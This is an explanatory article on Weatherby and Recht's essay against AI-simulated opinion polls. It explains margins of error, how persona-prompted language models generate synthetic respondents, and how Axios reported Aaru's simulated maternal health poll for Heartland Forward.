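# Weatherby and Recht's case against AI-simulated opinion polls (New York Times, April 2026)

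## The essay, its authors and how a simulated survey is made

Silicon sampling means putting survey questions to a large language model (LLM) that plays many different people, and treating the answers as survey data. An LLM is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and its answer to a survey question is one such continuation. In April 2026, Leif Weatherby of New York University and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, published a guest essay against the practice in *The New York Times*. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) lists the essay as "This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good", with a web address dated 6 April. Recht announced the essay on 7 April in *Unreal Is Here* (2026), which Theory of Computing Report republished, and wrote that it was in that morning's *Times*.

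Weatherby and Recht argue that polling data has value only because it sums up what actual people believe, so a model's output cannot take its place. They also argue that using simulated opinion as if it were real will spread distrust and make a bad information environment worse. Tangermann quotes the essay on both points in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, a report for the website Futurism. Weatherby and Recht had a recent example, since the news site Axios had in March reported a simulation by the startup Aaru as though it were a poll of American adults.

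Weatherby is a professor of German and the founding director of NYU's Digital Theory Lab, and works on literary theory, digital culture and the history of science. A lecture notice from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *How to Reason with Words* (2026), describes Weatherby's book *Language Machines* (2025) as arguing that LLMs "don't simulate cognition but instead generate culture". On that view, a model's reply to a survey question is a piece of writing in a familiar style and doesn't express anyone's opinion.

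Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences. According to the University of Chicago, where Recht was to give a talk, Recht studies the foundations of machine learning, including its mathematics, history and philosophy, and has written books including *The Irrational Decision* (2026). Recht first heard of silicon sampling from Kevin Munger at a conference in 2024 and could not believe that anyone took it seriously.

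Weatherby and Recht had already criticized ordinary polling before they took on simulated polls. In an earlier joint piece they called 2024 "the year the election forecasters gave up". A reply on a statistics blog, *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), objected that forecasters had known how uncertain the race was and had built that into their numbers, and that surveys, for all their faults, are pretty good. In the April post, Recht goes beyond forecasts and writes that both authors think the polling industry harms the public sphere.

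### How an ordinary poll works

Pollsters cannot ask every adult whether they support a measure, so they ask a sample and use its answers to estimate the share of all adults who do. For this to work, the sample must be chosen at random. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that the center picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by mail, so nobody can volunteer. Fox News (2026) uses a national list of registered voters instead. Its pollsters interview about 1,200 of them for each national survey, about three quarters by telephone and the rest online after a text message.

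Twelve hundred people may seem very few to speak for a country. Recht (2026), in *Polls Without People*, explains why they can be enough. If the sample is truly random, the expected gap between its average and the population's hardly depends on the size of the population. It depends on the size of the sample, and shrinks with the square root of that size. Pollsters report the gap as a margin of error, the range of error to expect from the chance selection of respondents alone:

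margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p the share who answer yes. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the answers have a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides that variance by n, and the square root of the result is the typical size of the chance error. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

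With 1,000 respondents and an even split, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, whose square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A reported 50% then means roughly 47 to 53. With 600 respondents, the margin is 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. Margins are larger for subgroups. If only 100 of the 1,000 respondents belong to a group, the margin for that group is nearly 10 points.

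All of this assumes that the people selected at random answer the poll. Most do not, which can skew the results if they differ from those who do. Suppose a country is evenly split over a law, and 3% of its supporters but only 2% of its opponents agree to an interview. The poll will show 60% support. Survey researchers call this nonresponse bias. The margin of error does not include it, so ten times as many interviews would shrink the margin of error but not the ten-point mistake.

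In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) describe an expensive random-sample survey that one of them commissioned a little over two weeks before the 2020 presidential election. After the usual corrections, the survey showed Joe Biden ahead by 20.8 points in the two-party vote, overstating his lead by more than 16 points. They argue that late deciders cannot account for an error that large.

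Response rates have fallen sharply. The average for Gallup's telephone surveys fell from 28% in 1997 to 7% in 2017, according to its *Still Listening*. Pew's telephone rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018, according to the pollster G. Elliott Morris in *All polls are models now* (Strength In Numbers, 2026). *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that roughly 0.5 to 2% of Americans now answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Enns and Marshall find rates of 1.6 to 3.4% for the most rigorous random-sample surveys, using recent figures from Pew, AP-NORC and the *New York Times*/Siena poll.

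That last range is not strictly comparable with the older telephone figures because it includes standing panels, whose response rate combines the share of people who joined, the share who stayed and the share who answered the particular survey. Enns and Marshall also work for Verasight, a survey firm that sells both random and non-random samples, so they have some commercial interest in the argument that random selection has lost its advantage. Even so, response rates have clearly fallen.

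The effect of a low response rate on accuracy is less clear. A poll with a 2% response rate can still be accurate if the 2% resemble everybody else, or if the pollster corrects well for the differences. Pollsters do this mainly by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a representative sample. The 2020 American National Election Study, an academic survey, got answers from 36.7% of the people it approached, and Trump supporters were still less likely than others to take part.

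In a passage of the essay that Tangermann quotes, Weatherby and Recht say simulation appeals to polling companies because it takes "a small fraction of the cost and time" of traditional polling. Pew, for example, recruits by letter, lets people answer by web or telephone, and pays its panel members an average of $11 a survey.

### How a silicon sample works

The basic procedure takes no special equipment, and anyone with access to an LLM can follow it.

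1. Draw a demographic profile: age, sex, race, education, income, place, often party. Some researchers copy these traits from real survey participants, one by one. Others draw them at random from the known make-up of the population, so that if a third of adults have a degree, about a third of the profiles will too.
2. Write the persona prompt, the instruction that tells the model whom to play.
3. Put the question, usually with the same answer options that a human survey would offer.
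4. Record the answer. An LLM works by giving a probability to each possible next word, so the researcher can either take one reply or read off how probable each option was.
5. Repeat with a new profile, perhaps a few thousand times. Each run starts afresh, and no synthetic respondent (one simulated person in the sample) has any memory of the others.
6. Add up the answers. The result is a topline, the overall percentage for the whole population, and as many subgroup figures as the researcher wants.

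A persona prompt and its question can be as short as this invented example:

> You are a 58-year-old white woman in rural Ohio. You finished high school, drive a school bus, earn about $38,000 a year and usually vote Republican. Answer as this person would. Should your county spend more on public libraries, less, or about the same as now? Reply with one of those three options and nothing else.

If the model returns "about the same", that answer becomes one row of data. Changing Ohio to Oregon and Republican to Democrat in the prompt may produce "more" in the next row. The process involves no interviews with real bus drivers. Each row records the answer that the model's training makes likely for a person of that description, which may differ from what such people currently think.

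The output looks just like that of a poll, and a researcher can calculate a margin of error for it, which is about 1 point with 10,000 synthetic respondents. This margin measures how much the total would vary if the researcher ran the same simulation again. It does not measure how far the model's answers are from the public's, and extra runs do not reduce that difference. The pollster with the lopsided response rates has a similar problem, but also has answers from some of the people in question.

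Every step also leaves the researcher with choices, such as which traits to include, how to word the persona, which model to use and how to turn its replies into numbers. Two firms could therefore follow the same six steps in good faith and publish different results. Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the University of Bern whose work Tangermann cites, found that a small number of such decisions can dramatically change how closely a silicon sample matches human data.

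*Using AI for Political Polling* (Schneier, Berger and colleagues, 2024) argues in favor of simulated polls, pointing out that simulated respondents "always pick up the phone". A campaign can try out two versions of a policy on them, ask for their reasons, and then narrow the audience to, say, married men of retirement age in rural Illinois who have no degree and lost a job in the last recession. A poll of 1,000 real Americans might include no such men. However, the ease of polling simulated versions of them does not show whether the answers are accurate.

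The same essay reports a failure that explains much of what commercial systems have since added. Schneier and colleagues ran survey questions through GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and got answers fairly close to those of real people on abortion and on approval of the Supreme Court. But the simulation reversed liberal and conservative views on American intervention in the Ukraine war. Its liberals mostly opposed intervention and likened it to the Iraq war, while its conservatives were hawkish. The real respondents had answered after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but the model's training data stopped in September 2021. To address this, Schneier and colleagues proposed letting each simulated person read current news before answering, from the outlets that people of the same description follow.

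Aaru does something like this by giving each simulated person the news and information that such a person would probably consume. Electric Twin, another company in the field, adds its clients' own data about the audience they want to imitate. It also makes several predictions for each synthetic respondent, using different models and prompts, and averages them. Other systems build a digital twin, a synthetic respondent based on detailed data about one real person, such as a long interview. These additions can give a model facts it lacked, and so may well correct an error like the one over Ukraine. They also add another assumption, because someone has to decide which news a given kind of person reads and what that person makes of it.

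The name and the method go back to *Out of One, Many*, a paper by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) at Brigham Young University in Utah, which they circulated in September 2022 and the journal *Political Analysis* published online in February 2023. Language models pick up prejudices from the text they learn from. Argyle and colleagues saw these as many slants that varied with the sort of person a prompt described, whereas people had often treated them as a single slant in everything a model produced. They reasoned that a suitable description should draw out the opinions of the matching group, so they turned the backgrounds of real survey participants into short backstories and had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answer in character. They called the results "silicon samples" and coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the model's capacity to reproduce the spread of answers in many different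 subgroups. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) credits them with demonstrating that capacity in GPT-3. They proposed the method for social science research, where a scholar might use a model as a proxy for a particular group. A good match with surveys that people had already answered does not establish that a model can report what the public thinks about something new. When Pew tried the more elaborate version with digital twins, Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported that it did a poor job of estimating the public mood.

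## What Weatherby and Recht argue, and which uses they object to

Weatherby and Recht make a claim about what public opinion is, and a separate claim about the damage that simulated opinion does. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Data about opinion has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans".
2. A silicon sample contains no actual humans. A language model answers all the questions.
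3. The result is therefore not public opinion, however close its numbers come to those of a real survey.
4. People who present it as public opinion pass off fiction as scientific and political knowledge, and this spreads distrust.
5. Simulated opinion should therefore not take the place of the real thing.

Tangermann quotes what the essay says about the value of opinion data, fictions that pass for knowledge, and distrust. The statement that no humans take part follows from Recht's definition of silicon sampling in the April post on Theory of Computing Report. The third step is an inference from the first two. If opinion data gets its value only from the people whose views it sums up, a model's predictions lack that value even when they are accurate.

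Evidence of accuracy therefore cannot refute the claim about meaning. If a newspaper invents a quotation from a mayor, the quotation is still invented even if the mayor later agrees with every word. Similarly, a model could match the true figure exactly, and a report that "52% of adults said yes" would still be false because no adults answered the question.

The second step of Weatherby and Recht's argument requires "summarizes" in the strict sense that fits a survey. A defender of the method could reply that an LLM learns from text people wrote, much of it expressing opinions, so its answers might count as an indirect summary of what people believe. But a survey counts each respondent once, or by a known weight, and anyone with the data can trace the total back to the answers. Nobody can do that with a model's output. Its training text contains more from prolific writers and nothing from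 people who don't write, old views mix with new ones, and the model fills in whatever is missing.

The third step also depends on what "public opinion" means. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026), a political science preprint, distinguishes the beliefs held by members of a community from the answers researchers get from them with imperfect instruments. If public opinion means the answers, a simulation contains none, and the third step is true by definition. If it means the beliefs, a poll only estimates them, and a simulation might estimate them too, well or badly. "Most adults trust their doctor" could be true even if nobody had asked any adults, though the publisher would have weak grounds for printing it. The argument therefore holds most strictly for statements about what people said, and depends more on evidence for statements about what they believe.

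### Summary, measurement and prediction

Recht's April post helps explain why many people see a good match with real polls as a complete defense of simulated ones. A survey percentage can summarize the answers, measure the opinion of a wider population or predict an outcome, and Recht thinks the language of statistics leads people to confuse these three uses. In an invented example, 520 of 1,000 survey respondents say yes to building a bridge, and a simulation gives the same result.

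| Use of the figure | 1,000 people | 1,000 synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 52% of the people who answered said yes. | 52% of the model's runs returned yes. |
| Measurement | About 52% of adults favor the bridge, if the people who answered resemble the rest. | No adult supplied an answer, so the figure describes the model. |
| Prediction | The bridge will get about 52% in a referendum, if voters resemble the respondents and keep to their view. | The bridge will get about 52% in a referendum, if the model is good at calling such votes. |

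The summary requires only arithmetic. The measurement requires an assumption about people who did not answer, and the prediction requires further assumptions about turnout and the future.

The poll and the simulation compete on equal terms only as predictions. A prediction is good if it comes true, whether or not the forecaster spoke to anyone. Recht accepts this and even writes that someone who only wants to predict is "probably better off not talking to people at all". The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has criticized both Weatherby's and Recht's views on polling, lends this some support. In *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), he writes that the state of the economy and other political "fundamentals" get a forecaster most of the way to predicting an election result, and that polls add only a little. A firm can therefore prove that its simulation is an excellent forecaster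 without showing that it measures opinion.

Recht blames political journalism for the confusion, arguing that the media stopped using polls to understand what people think and began using them to call elections. The post calls this "the Nate Silverization of political coverage", after the forecaster Nate Silver. Once prediction is the only goal, interviews look like an expensive step that a forecaster may as well drop. Weatherby (2023) made a similar complaint in *"Stats Bros" Are Sucking the Life Out of Politics*, arguing that forecasters keep updating a picture of the present, built from the past, while their audience treats them as people who know the future. Readers then watch the forecast in hope and panic, as though they could do nothing about the result.

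But the habit is older than Silver. Nieman Reports' *The Problem with Polls Isn't Technological, It's Political* describes election prediction as journalism from the start. George Gallup, who founded the field in 1935, was a professor of journalism and sold a service to newspapers. Congress investigated the industry several times over its "scientific" predictions. Gelman dates the change to 2008, when Silver and others called something like 49 of the 50 states correctly and averages of polls became a regular part of campaign news. Recht's claim therefore describes how far the practice has spread better than it explains where the practice came from.

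One of Silver's own colleagues agrees with Recht about what polls are for. In *AI polls are fake polls*, published in Silver's newsletter the same month as the essay, the colleague writes that forecasters may feed polls into their models, but that a poll's main purpose is to gather new data about what people think and feel.

### The claim about harm, and Lippmann

The claim about harm is empirical and could be false even if the claim about meaning is true. For example, a clearly labeled simulation might mislead nobody.

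The essay also warns that simulated polls could both mislead people about public opinion and make them distrust real polls. They usually mislead only when the number is wrong. If a simulation shows that 70% of parents accept a vaccine and the true share is 50%, a health department may cancel a campaign that it needs. But even if the simulated number was right, a reader who learns that the poll had no respondents may believe the next real poll less. Better models would reduce the risk of misleading people but might not reduce distrust.

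An article on News Arena India gives some reason to expect that wrong numbers would go unnoticed. It says engineers can correct or retrain a system that performs worse because of synthetic data, but researchers with distorted opinion data may not notice until their conclusions have shaped public policy, business decisions or further research. The effect on trust would be harder to isolate, because trust in polls was already low. The New York Review of Books describes the 2020 polls as the least accurate since 1980 and says the polling industry has yet to recover fully from a reputational crisis.

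Tangermann quotes another of the essay's warnings, about a power to "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks", and links it to invented responses. The warning would apply equally to a conventional pollster whose corrections change the result, and Recht believes that ordinary polls contain a good deal of simulation.

Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) gave the classic account of how people come to act on false pictures of the world. The opening chapter describes an island where English, French and German residents were still gossiping about a Paris murder trial in September 1914. Their countries had been at war for six weeks, but the mail steamer had not yet brought the news. Lippmann argued that people respond to the picture in their heads, which he called a pseudo-environment, and that in politics nearly all of this picture comes second-hand.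 A simulated poll fits this account well, since it gives readers a picture of their fellow citizens that they cannot check for themselves.

Lippmann is less help on the value of opinion data. The book came out thirteen years before Gallup founded scientific polling, so it does not assess sample surveys, and Lippmann was skeptical of the opinions they collect. In a passage that Art and Popular Culture's *Public Opinion (book)* quotes, Lippmann writes that people dealing with the world beyond their reach cannot rely on "the accidents of casual opinion". He put his hope in independent bodies of experts, who would make distant facts intelligible to those who had to decide. He would have considered even an accurate count of public opinion a poor guide. Anyone arguing against simulated polls can therefore cite the book on the danger of fictions, but needs another source for the premise that summaries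 of real opinion are worth having.

### Which uses they object to

Recht's post and the accounts of the essay identify these targets:

- **Publishing simulated results as findings about the public.** The Axios story is the leading example both in Tangermann's report and in Recht's post, where Recht calls Aaru's product "fake polls".
- **Replacing interviews at polling firms.** Tangermann quotes the essay on polling companies that see an opportunity to have AI agents simulate survey responses, and reports that it mentions a partnership with Gallup. Recht writes of "tossing out the expensive part of the process", meaning the part where pollsters ask people questions.
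- **Running social science experiments on LLMs.** Recht defines silicon sampling by this use and calls it absurd. Tangermann reports that the essay also mentions a partnership with Stanford University, and quotes its fear that fictions will become scientific knowledge.

Weatherby and Recht write that silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere", a line Key (2026) quotes in *It's kind of like magic* in the *New Statesman*. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election.

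The objection covers more uses if it concerns simulated polling itself than if it concerns only how the results are presented. Echo Group's *Public Opinion Requires the Public* (2026) reads the essay as saying that it is wrong to present a result as what the public thinks if no people took part. Echo Group is a company that promotes AI as a way of hearing from real people, so it has an interest in the matter, but its paraphrase is reasonable. On that reading, an honest label would meet the objection. Recht goes further in his post. He finds it absurd for a psychologist to run an experiment on an LLM, even if the psychologist reports this openly and deceives nobody, presumably because the experiment yields facts about a model when the psychologist wanted facts about people.

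The available accounts do not show what Weatherby and Recht think of several milder uses, including testing a questionnaire before it goes to people. In *AI simulations of audience attitudes and policy preferences*, Wihbey and D'Alonzo review the research and recommend LLMs for preliminary jobs such as refining a survey, while keeping human samples as the standard for the data itself. Tangermann cites that paper in support of the essay's position. Weatherby and Recht's argument does not apply to this use, because a researcher who asks a model whether a question is confusing makes no claim about the public, and people answer the final version.

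It is less clear whether the essay's objection applies to private market research. Businesses use synthetic audiences to test ideas they do not want to leak, and Key observes that if the results are wrong, the company that launches a failed product bears the consequences. No newspaper reader is misled. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, says polls and simulations are different tools and warns against using one to do the other's job. Someone who accepts the essay's first premise would have to conclude that the company's figures have no value as opinion data, but could still accept that they have some value as a sales forecast.

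Political campaigns raise a further difficulty. Key reports that Aaru boasts of technology "used to select candidates for office", and that the British company Prime Radiant is developing a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. A campaign that gets this wrong may lose, much like the company with the failed product. But voters also lose something if a party chooses its candidate by consulting imitations of them. James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences, told Key that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy should speak to real people.

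A government that consults a simulation in private is the hardest case for the narrow reading. It misleads no reader because it publishes no false poll, but its decisions affect people whom nobody consulted. Jon Nash of Prime Radiant told Key that policy work has very little appetite for anything synthetic, because it lacks credibility. Key also describes some interest at the top of the British government, citing a report in *The Spectator* that the prime minister's then chief of staff was experimenting with synthetic voters.

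### If a simulation always matched

Suppose a simulation matched real surveys on every question, year after year, to within their margin of error. A mayor who wanted to know whether residents would accept a new tax could get the same figure from either, and could get it from the simulation within hours, so paying for interviews would seem a waste of the residents' money.

Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955) describes an extreme version of this idea. As Morris retells it, a computer called Multivac selects one citizen as Voter of the Year, interviews that person at length and infers how every other American would vote. It then fills every elected office in the country without anyone casting a ballot. Even if Multivac gets every vote right, a reader may feel that the citizens have lost something.

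One reply is that a simulation contains no new information. In *AI polls are fake polls*, Silver's colleague describes polling as a way of collecting data, and a silicon sample as a model that turns existing inputs into a guess at what a poll would show. Information theory has a standard result, the data processing inequality, that makes the point exact:

I(O; S) ≤ I(O; D)

Here O is what people currently think, D is everything that goes into the model (its training text, the demographic profiles and any news the firm adds) and S is the simulated result. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Current opinion can affect the result only through the inputs, so the result cannot contain more information about current opinion than the inputs do. An interview is not subject to this limit because it adds new input from a person.

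The theorem doesn't measure how much information the inputs contain. They may already include nearly everything a poll would find, and a model may extract what no human reader could have worked out from the same material. So the reply is correct about where information comes from, but it doesn't show that a simulation is useless. In a comment in the same article, Silver concludes from the reply that original data becomes more valuable by comparison as AI makes inference cheaper, because every competitor can run the model but only one has the interviews.

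A second reply, suggested by Silver's example, is that opinions change. A model might estimate reasonably well, from data on similar voters, what young Black men who voted for Trump would say, but it would miss a later shift in that group's opinion. An ordinary poll might miss it too. Suppose such voters make up 2% of adults. A poll of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, with a margin of error of 22 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 interviews within the group. Silver therefore advises campaigns to spend more on finding these voters, and the argument from change supports that kind of survey much better than a routine national poll.

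The website of Harvard's Ash Center carries a proposal to remedy the error over Ukraine with AI agents that read current news. This might work well when an event resembles earlier ones. Fintan Smith, a pollster who co-founded the firm Convergent Opinion, gave Key an example of an event without precedent. If the main party leaders put on chicken costumes and ran around Westminster hitting people, he said, a model would have no reference point for how voters would react. The proposal is also partly circular. The news that the agents read includes reports of polls, so an agent may detect a change in opinion because a pollster has already detected it by asking people.

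The supposition that the simulation "always matches" runs into the same difficulty, because someone has to keep conducting real surveys to know that it does. Joseph Wright, whose start-up Semilattice is working on simulations of complex systems, told Key that people will come to trust synthetic samples as they trust weather forecasts, because "everyone notices that when it says it'll rain, it mostly does". Anyone can check a rain forecast by looking outside, and an election forecast can be checked against the count, but the closest equivalent for opinion on a tax or a war is a survey of people. Recht raises a related problem about engineering simulators in a later post, asking what high fidelity means and how anyone could validate a claim to have it. A mostly simulated system of opinion research could perhaps use far fewer human surveys than today, but it would still need some.

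The remaining reply, that polls should give people a voice, does not depend on doubts about accuracy. Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center allows that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people, because polls let leaders know what hardships people are experiencing and what they would like the government to do differently. Natalie Jackson, a vice president at the polling firm GQR, likewise argues in *AI polls are fake polls* that simulations should be kept out of politics because pollsters are trying to represent "the voice of the people".

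A poll gives people a limited voice. A survey of 1,000 American adults reaches fewer than one in 200,000 of them, and those it reaches usually choose from a list of answers that the pollster wrote. It represents everyone else through people who resemble them, which a simulation also tries to do. But the people in a poll can refuse a question, change their minds or give an unexpected answer, and the pollster has to record it. With random selection, nearly everyone also has a chance of being asked. How much this matters depends on the subject. A shopper loses little if a soap company simulates opinion about a new scent, while a resident has more reason to object if a council simulates opinion about closing the local school, even if the simulated figure is correct.

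### The authors' view of the polling industry

Weatherby and Recht are unusual defenders of polling, because they think the industry harms the public sphere. They were even harsher in an earlier joint piece, which Gelman quotes in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*. They wrote that low response rates and statistical corrections have made polling useless and turned it into "a special kind of obfuscated punditry", and that the survey industry "needs a tear-down". Recht added in a comment, "If you can't randomly sample, you shouldn't survey."

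These views do not contradict the essay's first premise, because someone can hold that opinion data has value only to the extent that it summarizes what people believe and also think that most polls now do this badly. Recht's objections to modern polls and to silicon sampling are also related. He objects to modern polls because they use models for much of what random selection once did, and to silicon sampling because it uses a model in place of people. On this view, simulated polls are the last stage of a decline in polling that had already begun.

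The claim about distrust fits less well. If ordinary polls are useless, people would be right to distrust them, and a scandal over simulated polls might even do some good by making readers more careful. To count distrust as a harm, Weatherby and Recht need to say that it would spread to something that deserves trust, such as a well-conducted survey or other research that depends on people's answers. Weatherby, at least, seems to see some use in polls. In a 2023 article, Weatherby wrote that politicians should use polling data to see what they need to do to convince people, and that the last thing the left needs is a politics based entirely on "vibes".

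Recht's rule about random samples causes more trouble because it excludes so much. Gelman replies that there are essentially no random samples of humans, whether in politics, marketing or public health, so the rule would forbid nearly every survey ever done. If so, the rule would put a silicon sample in the same class as a careful survey with some nonresponse, and the essay's argument depends on a difference between them. Gelman instead treats accuracy as a matter of degree. Polls are typically off by about 3 percentage points, which is too much to call a close election but good enough to show roughly what the public thinks.

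Readers can accept the case against simulated polls without sharing Weatherby and Recht's low opinion of real ones. Morris concedes in Strength In Numbers that modeling accounts for perhaps half or more of a modern poll, a figure Morris calls a guess. Morris still considers a well-conducted poll the only instrument that shows what Americans want from their government, rather than what the loudest faction of a primary electorate wants. A reader who agrees with Morris has more reason than Weatherby and Recht to worry about simulated polls, because that reader values real polls more.

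## The maternal health poll that Axios reported in March 2026

In March 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy group in Bentonville, Arkansas, launched Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America, a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years, mainly through action by the states. About 18 American women die of causes related to pregnancy for every 100,000 live births, more than twice the rate of the early 1980s, according to government figures cited in the campaign's slide presentation. Heartland Forward commissioned a national poll from Aaru to accompany the launch, and Aaru simulated responses instead of interviewing people.

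According to Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a short summary of the results, 88% of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem, but only 43.6% know that the US has a higher rate than comparable countries. Most support more federal funding to reduce maternal mortality (78.8%), paid maternity leave from employers (79.2%), and longer coverage after a birth under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes (75.7%). Majorities in every audience trust physicians (52.6% overall) and nurses (52.1%) as "messengers" on the subject.

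Heartland Forward also writes that nearly 60% of respondents report complications during pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. A model might be able to estimate how many people have had that experience, but a synthetic respondent has never been pregnant and has no sister or friend who has, so it has no such experience to report. Heartland Forward then reports separately that more than 86% of these respondents support policy action.

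### How Heartland Forward described the method

A note at the end of the summary discloses the simulation. Heartland Forward writes that traditional polling samples a small dataset, which Aaru expands "by simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". A reader could easily take this to mean that Aaru interviewed some people and extrapolated from their answers. The note doesn't mention artificial intelligence or language models. Heartland Forward also leaves out the questions, the number of synthetic respondents and the dates, although it gives most percentages to a tenth of a point. Silver's colleague complains in *AI polls are fake polls* that the statement doesn't really explain how the model works.

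The same note claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects. This is partly true. Software doesn't get tired, and there is no interviewer to please. Nonresponse bias in the narrow sense also disappears, because nobody can refuse to answer. But bias means any consistent gap between an estimate and the truth, whatever its cause, and a model trained mostly on the writing of educated people may lean toward their views in every run. Silver's colleague calls the suggestion that simulations have no biases of their own "frankly preposterous". Heartland Forward also describes Aaru's data as exceptionally accurate but cites no test, and Aaru's simulation of the 2024 presidential election had given Kamala Harris a slight edge.

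Heartland Forward (2026) announced the results in a press release on 19 March, saying that Americans are united on maternal health and have given a "clear national mandate". The release refers throughout to Americans, respondents and "the poll". The group writes only near the end, in a note about the research, that Aaru used a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". A copy saved the same day, titled *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health*, already contains that sentence, so Heartland Forward did not add it in response to criticism.

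The sentence names the method but otherwise uses the terms of an ordinary survey, although Aaru did not survey any adults. Heartland Forward adds that there were "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states with high death rates. Pollsters oversample small subgroups to get enough responses from them. Mississippi, for example, would supply only about nine people in a national sample of 1,000, so a pollster who wanted to report on the state would interview a few hundred more people there. In a simulation, the researcher only runs the model more often on profiles from Mississippi, without interviewing anyone there.

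The claims about party are even harder to check. Heartland Forward describes a "bipartisan groundswell" and says that support holds across political lines. Yet it doesn't list party among the traits that define its fifteen audiences, which are geography, race, gender, insurance status and education, and neither the release nor the summary gives a figure for Republicans or Democrats. Aaru may well have included party in its profiles, but the only evidence readers have that Republicans and Democrats agreed is the client's own statement.

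*Maternal Health Poll Key Findings*, the Heartland Forward web page that introduces the summary, describes a "new national poll" and its findings about "the American public" but does not mention simulation. Heartland Forward was more explicit in a release about another Aaru poll, on readiness for AI, where it described Aaru's leaders as pioneers in applying language systems to simulation and mentioned AI agents.

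### How the wording changed at Axios

Axios used the findings in an interview with Olivia Walton, the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health center. The interview appeared on the day of the release, when Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026) listed it just above an ordinary survey by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos. Only one sentence in Axios' *Olivia Walton* reports a finding about the public from the simulation. The current version of that sentence attributes to Aaru the finding that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", without giving a percentage or using the word "poll".

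Besides omitting the method, Axios changed the finding. Heartland Forward had reported which kinds of messengers the public would trust to talk about maternal health, which a campaign needs to know when choosing who appears in its advertisements. The finding concerned physicians and nurses in general, but Axios described trust in people's own doctors and nurses and did not limit it to maternal health.

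Surveys of real people suggest how much difference the word "own" can make. In a Gallup poll of December 2025, 57% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of medical doctors as high or very high, according to AONL's *Nurses ranked most trusted profession again* (2026), a notice from an association of nurse leaders. When pollsters ask about a person's own doctor, the figure is closer to 87%. The questions differ in other ways too, so that word doesn't explain the whole 30-point gap, but people can clearly think less of a profession than of the member they know.

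Axios later inserted the words "an AI simulation research firm" after Aaru's name and disclosed the change in an editor's note. It did not correct the claim about "people" or the word "own", or say in the note that no people took part. Readers unfamiliar with AI simulation research could still assume that the firm had surveyed the public, perhaps with some help from AI. Axios could have fully corrected the claim in one sentence by writing that, in a simulation by Aaru, most of the AI-generated respondents trusted physicians and nurses as messengers on maternal health.

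Tangermann's claim that silicon sampling "tricked Axios" is too generous to Axios. Heartland Forward's release of the same day named a simulation-based method at the end, and a reporter who read that far could have asked what it meant. But Heartland Forward had written everything above that line as though people had answered.

On 31 March, the northwest Arkansas edition of Axios, which covers Heartland Forward's home town, reported on the campaign again. *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* attributes to the nonprofit the figure that 88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue. It also cites "Heartland's data" that more than two-thirds support federal funding, Medicaid expansion and paid family leave. The article mentions neither Aaru nor simulation, so it gives readers no reason to doubt that the 88% were people. Tangermann dates the correction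 of Axios' first story to March, so Axios had probably already corrected that story when it published this one.

| Publication | Whom the findings describe | What readers learn about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Heartland Forward, summary of results | "Americans", "respondents" | A closing note says that Aaru simulates individuals. |
| Heartland Forward, press release | "Americans", "respondents" | A note near the end mentions simulation-based polling. |
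| Heartland Forward, introductory web page | "The American public" | Nothing |
| Axios, interview as first published | "People" | Nothing |
| Axios, interview after the editor's note | "People" | Aaru is an AI simulation research firm. |
| Axios, northwest Arkansas edition | "Americans" | Nothing |

This sequence supports Weatherby and Recht's warning about fictions that pass for knowledge, at least on labeling. Nobody had to lie about the method. Heartland Forward put the disclosure where a hurried reader would miss it, and reporters who shortened the material left it out. A label in a closing note is weak protection because journalists usually repeat a poll's percentages without its notes. If Heartland Forward had written "simulated respondents" in the same sentence as the 88%, a reporter would have had to remove the words deliberately.

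The Arkansas article also repeats the finding that awareness is lowest in the communities most affected. A campaign might act on this result by spending more on public information in the South and in rural areas. In the simulation, which surveyed no real people, more than two in five respondents in the Northeast and on the West Coast called the problem extremely serious, compared with roughly one in four in Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas. The real regions may differ in that way, but the model could also produce this pattern if it had learned a stereotype of Southerners as poorly informed about health, whether or not the stereotype was true.

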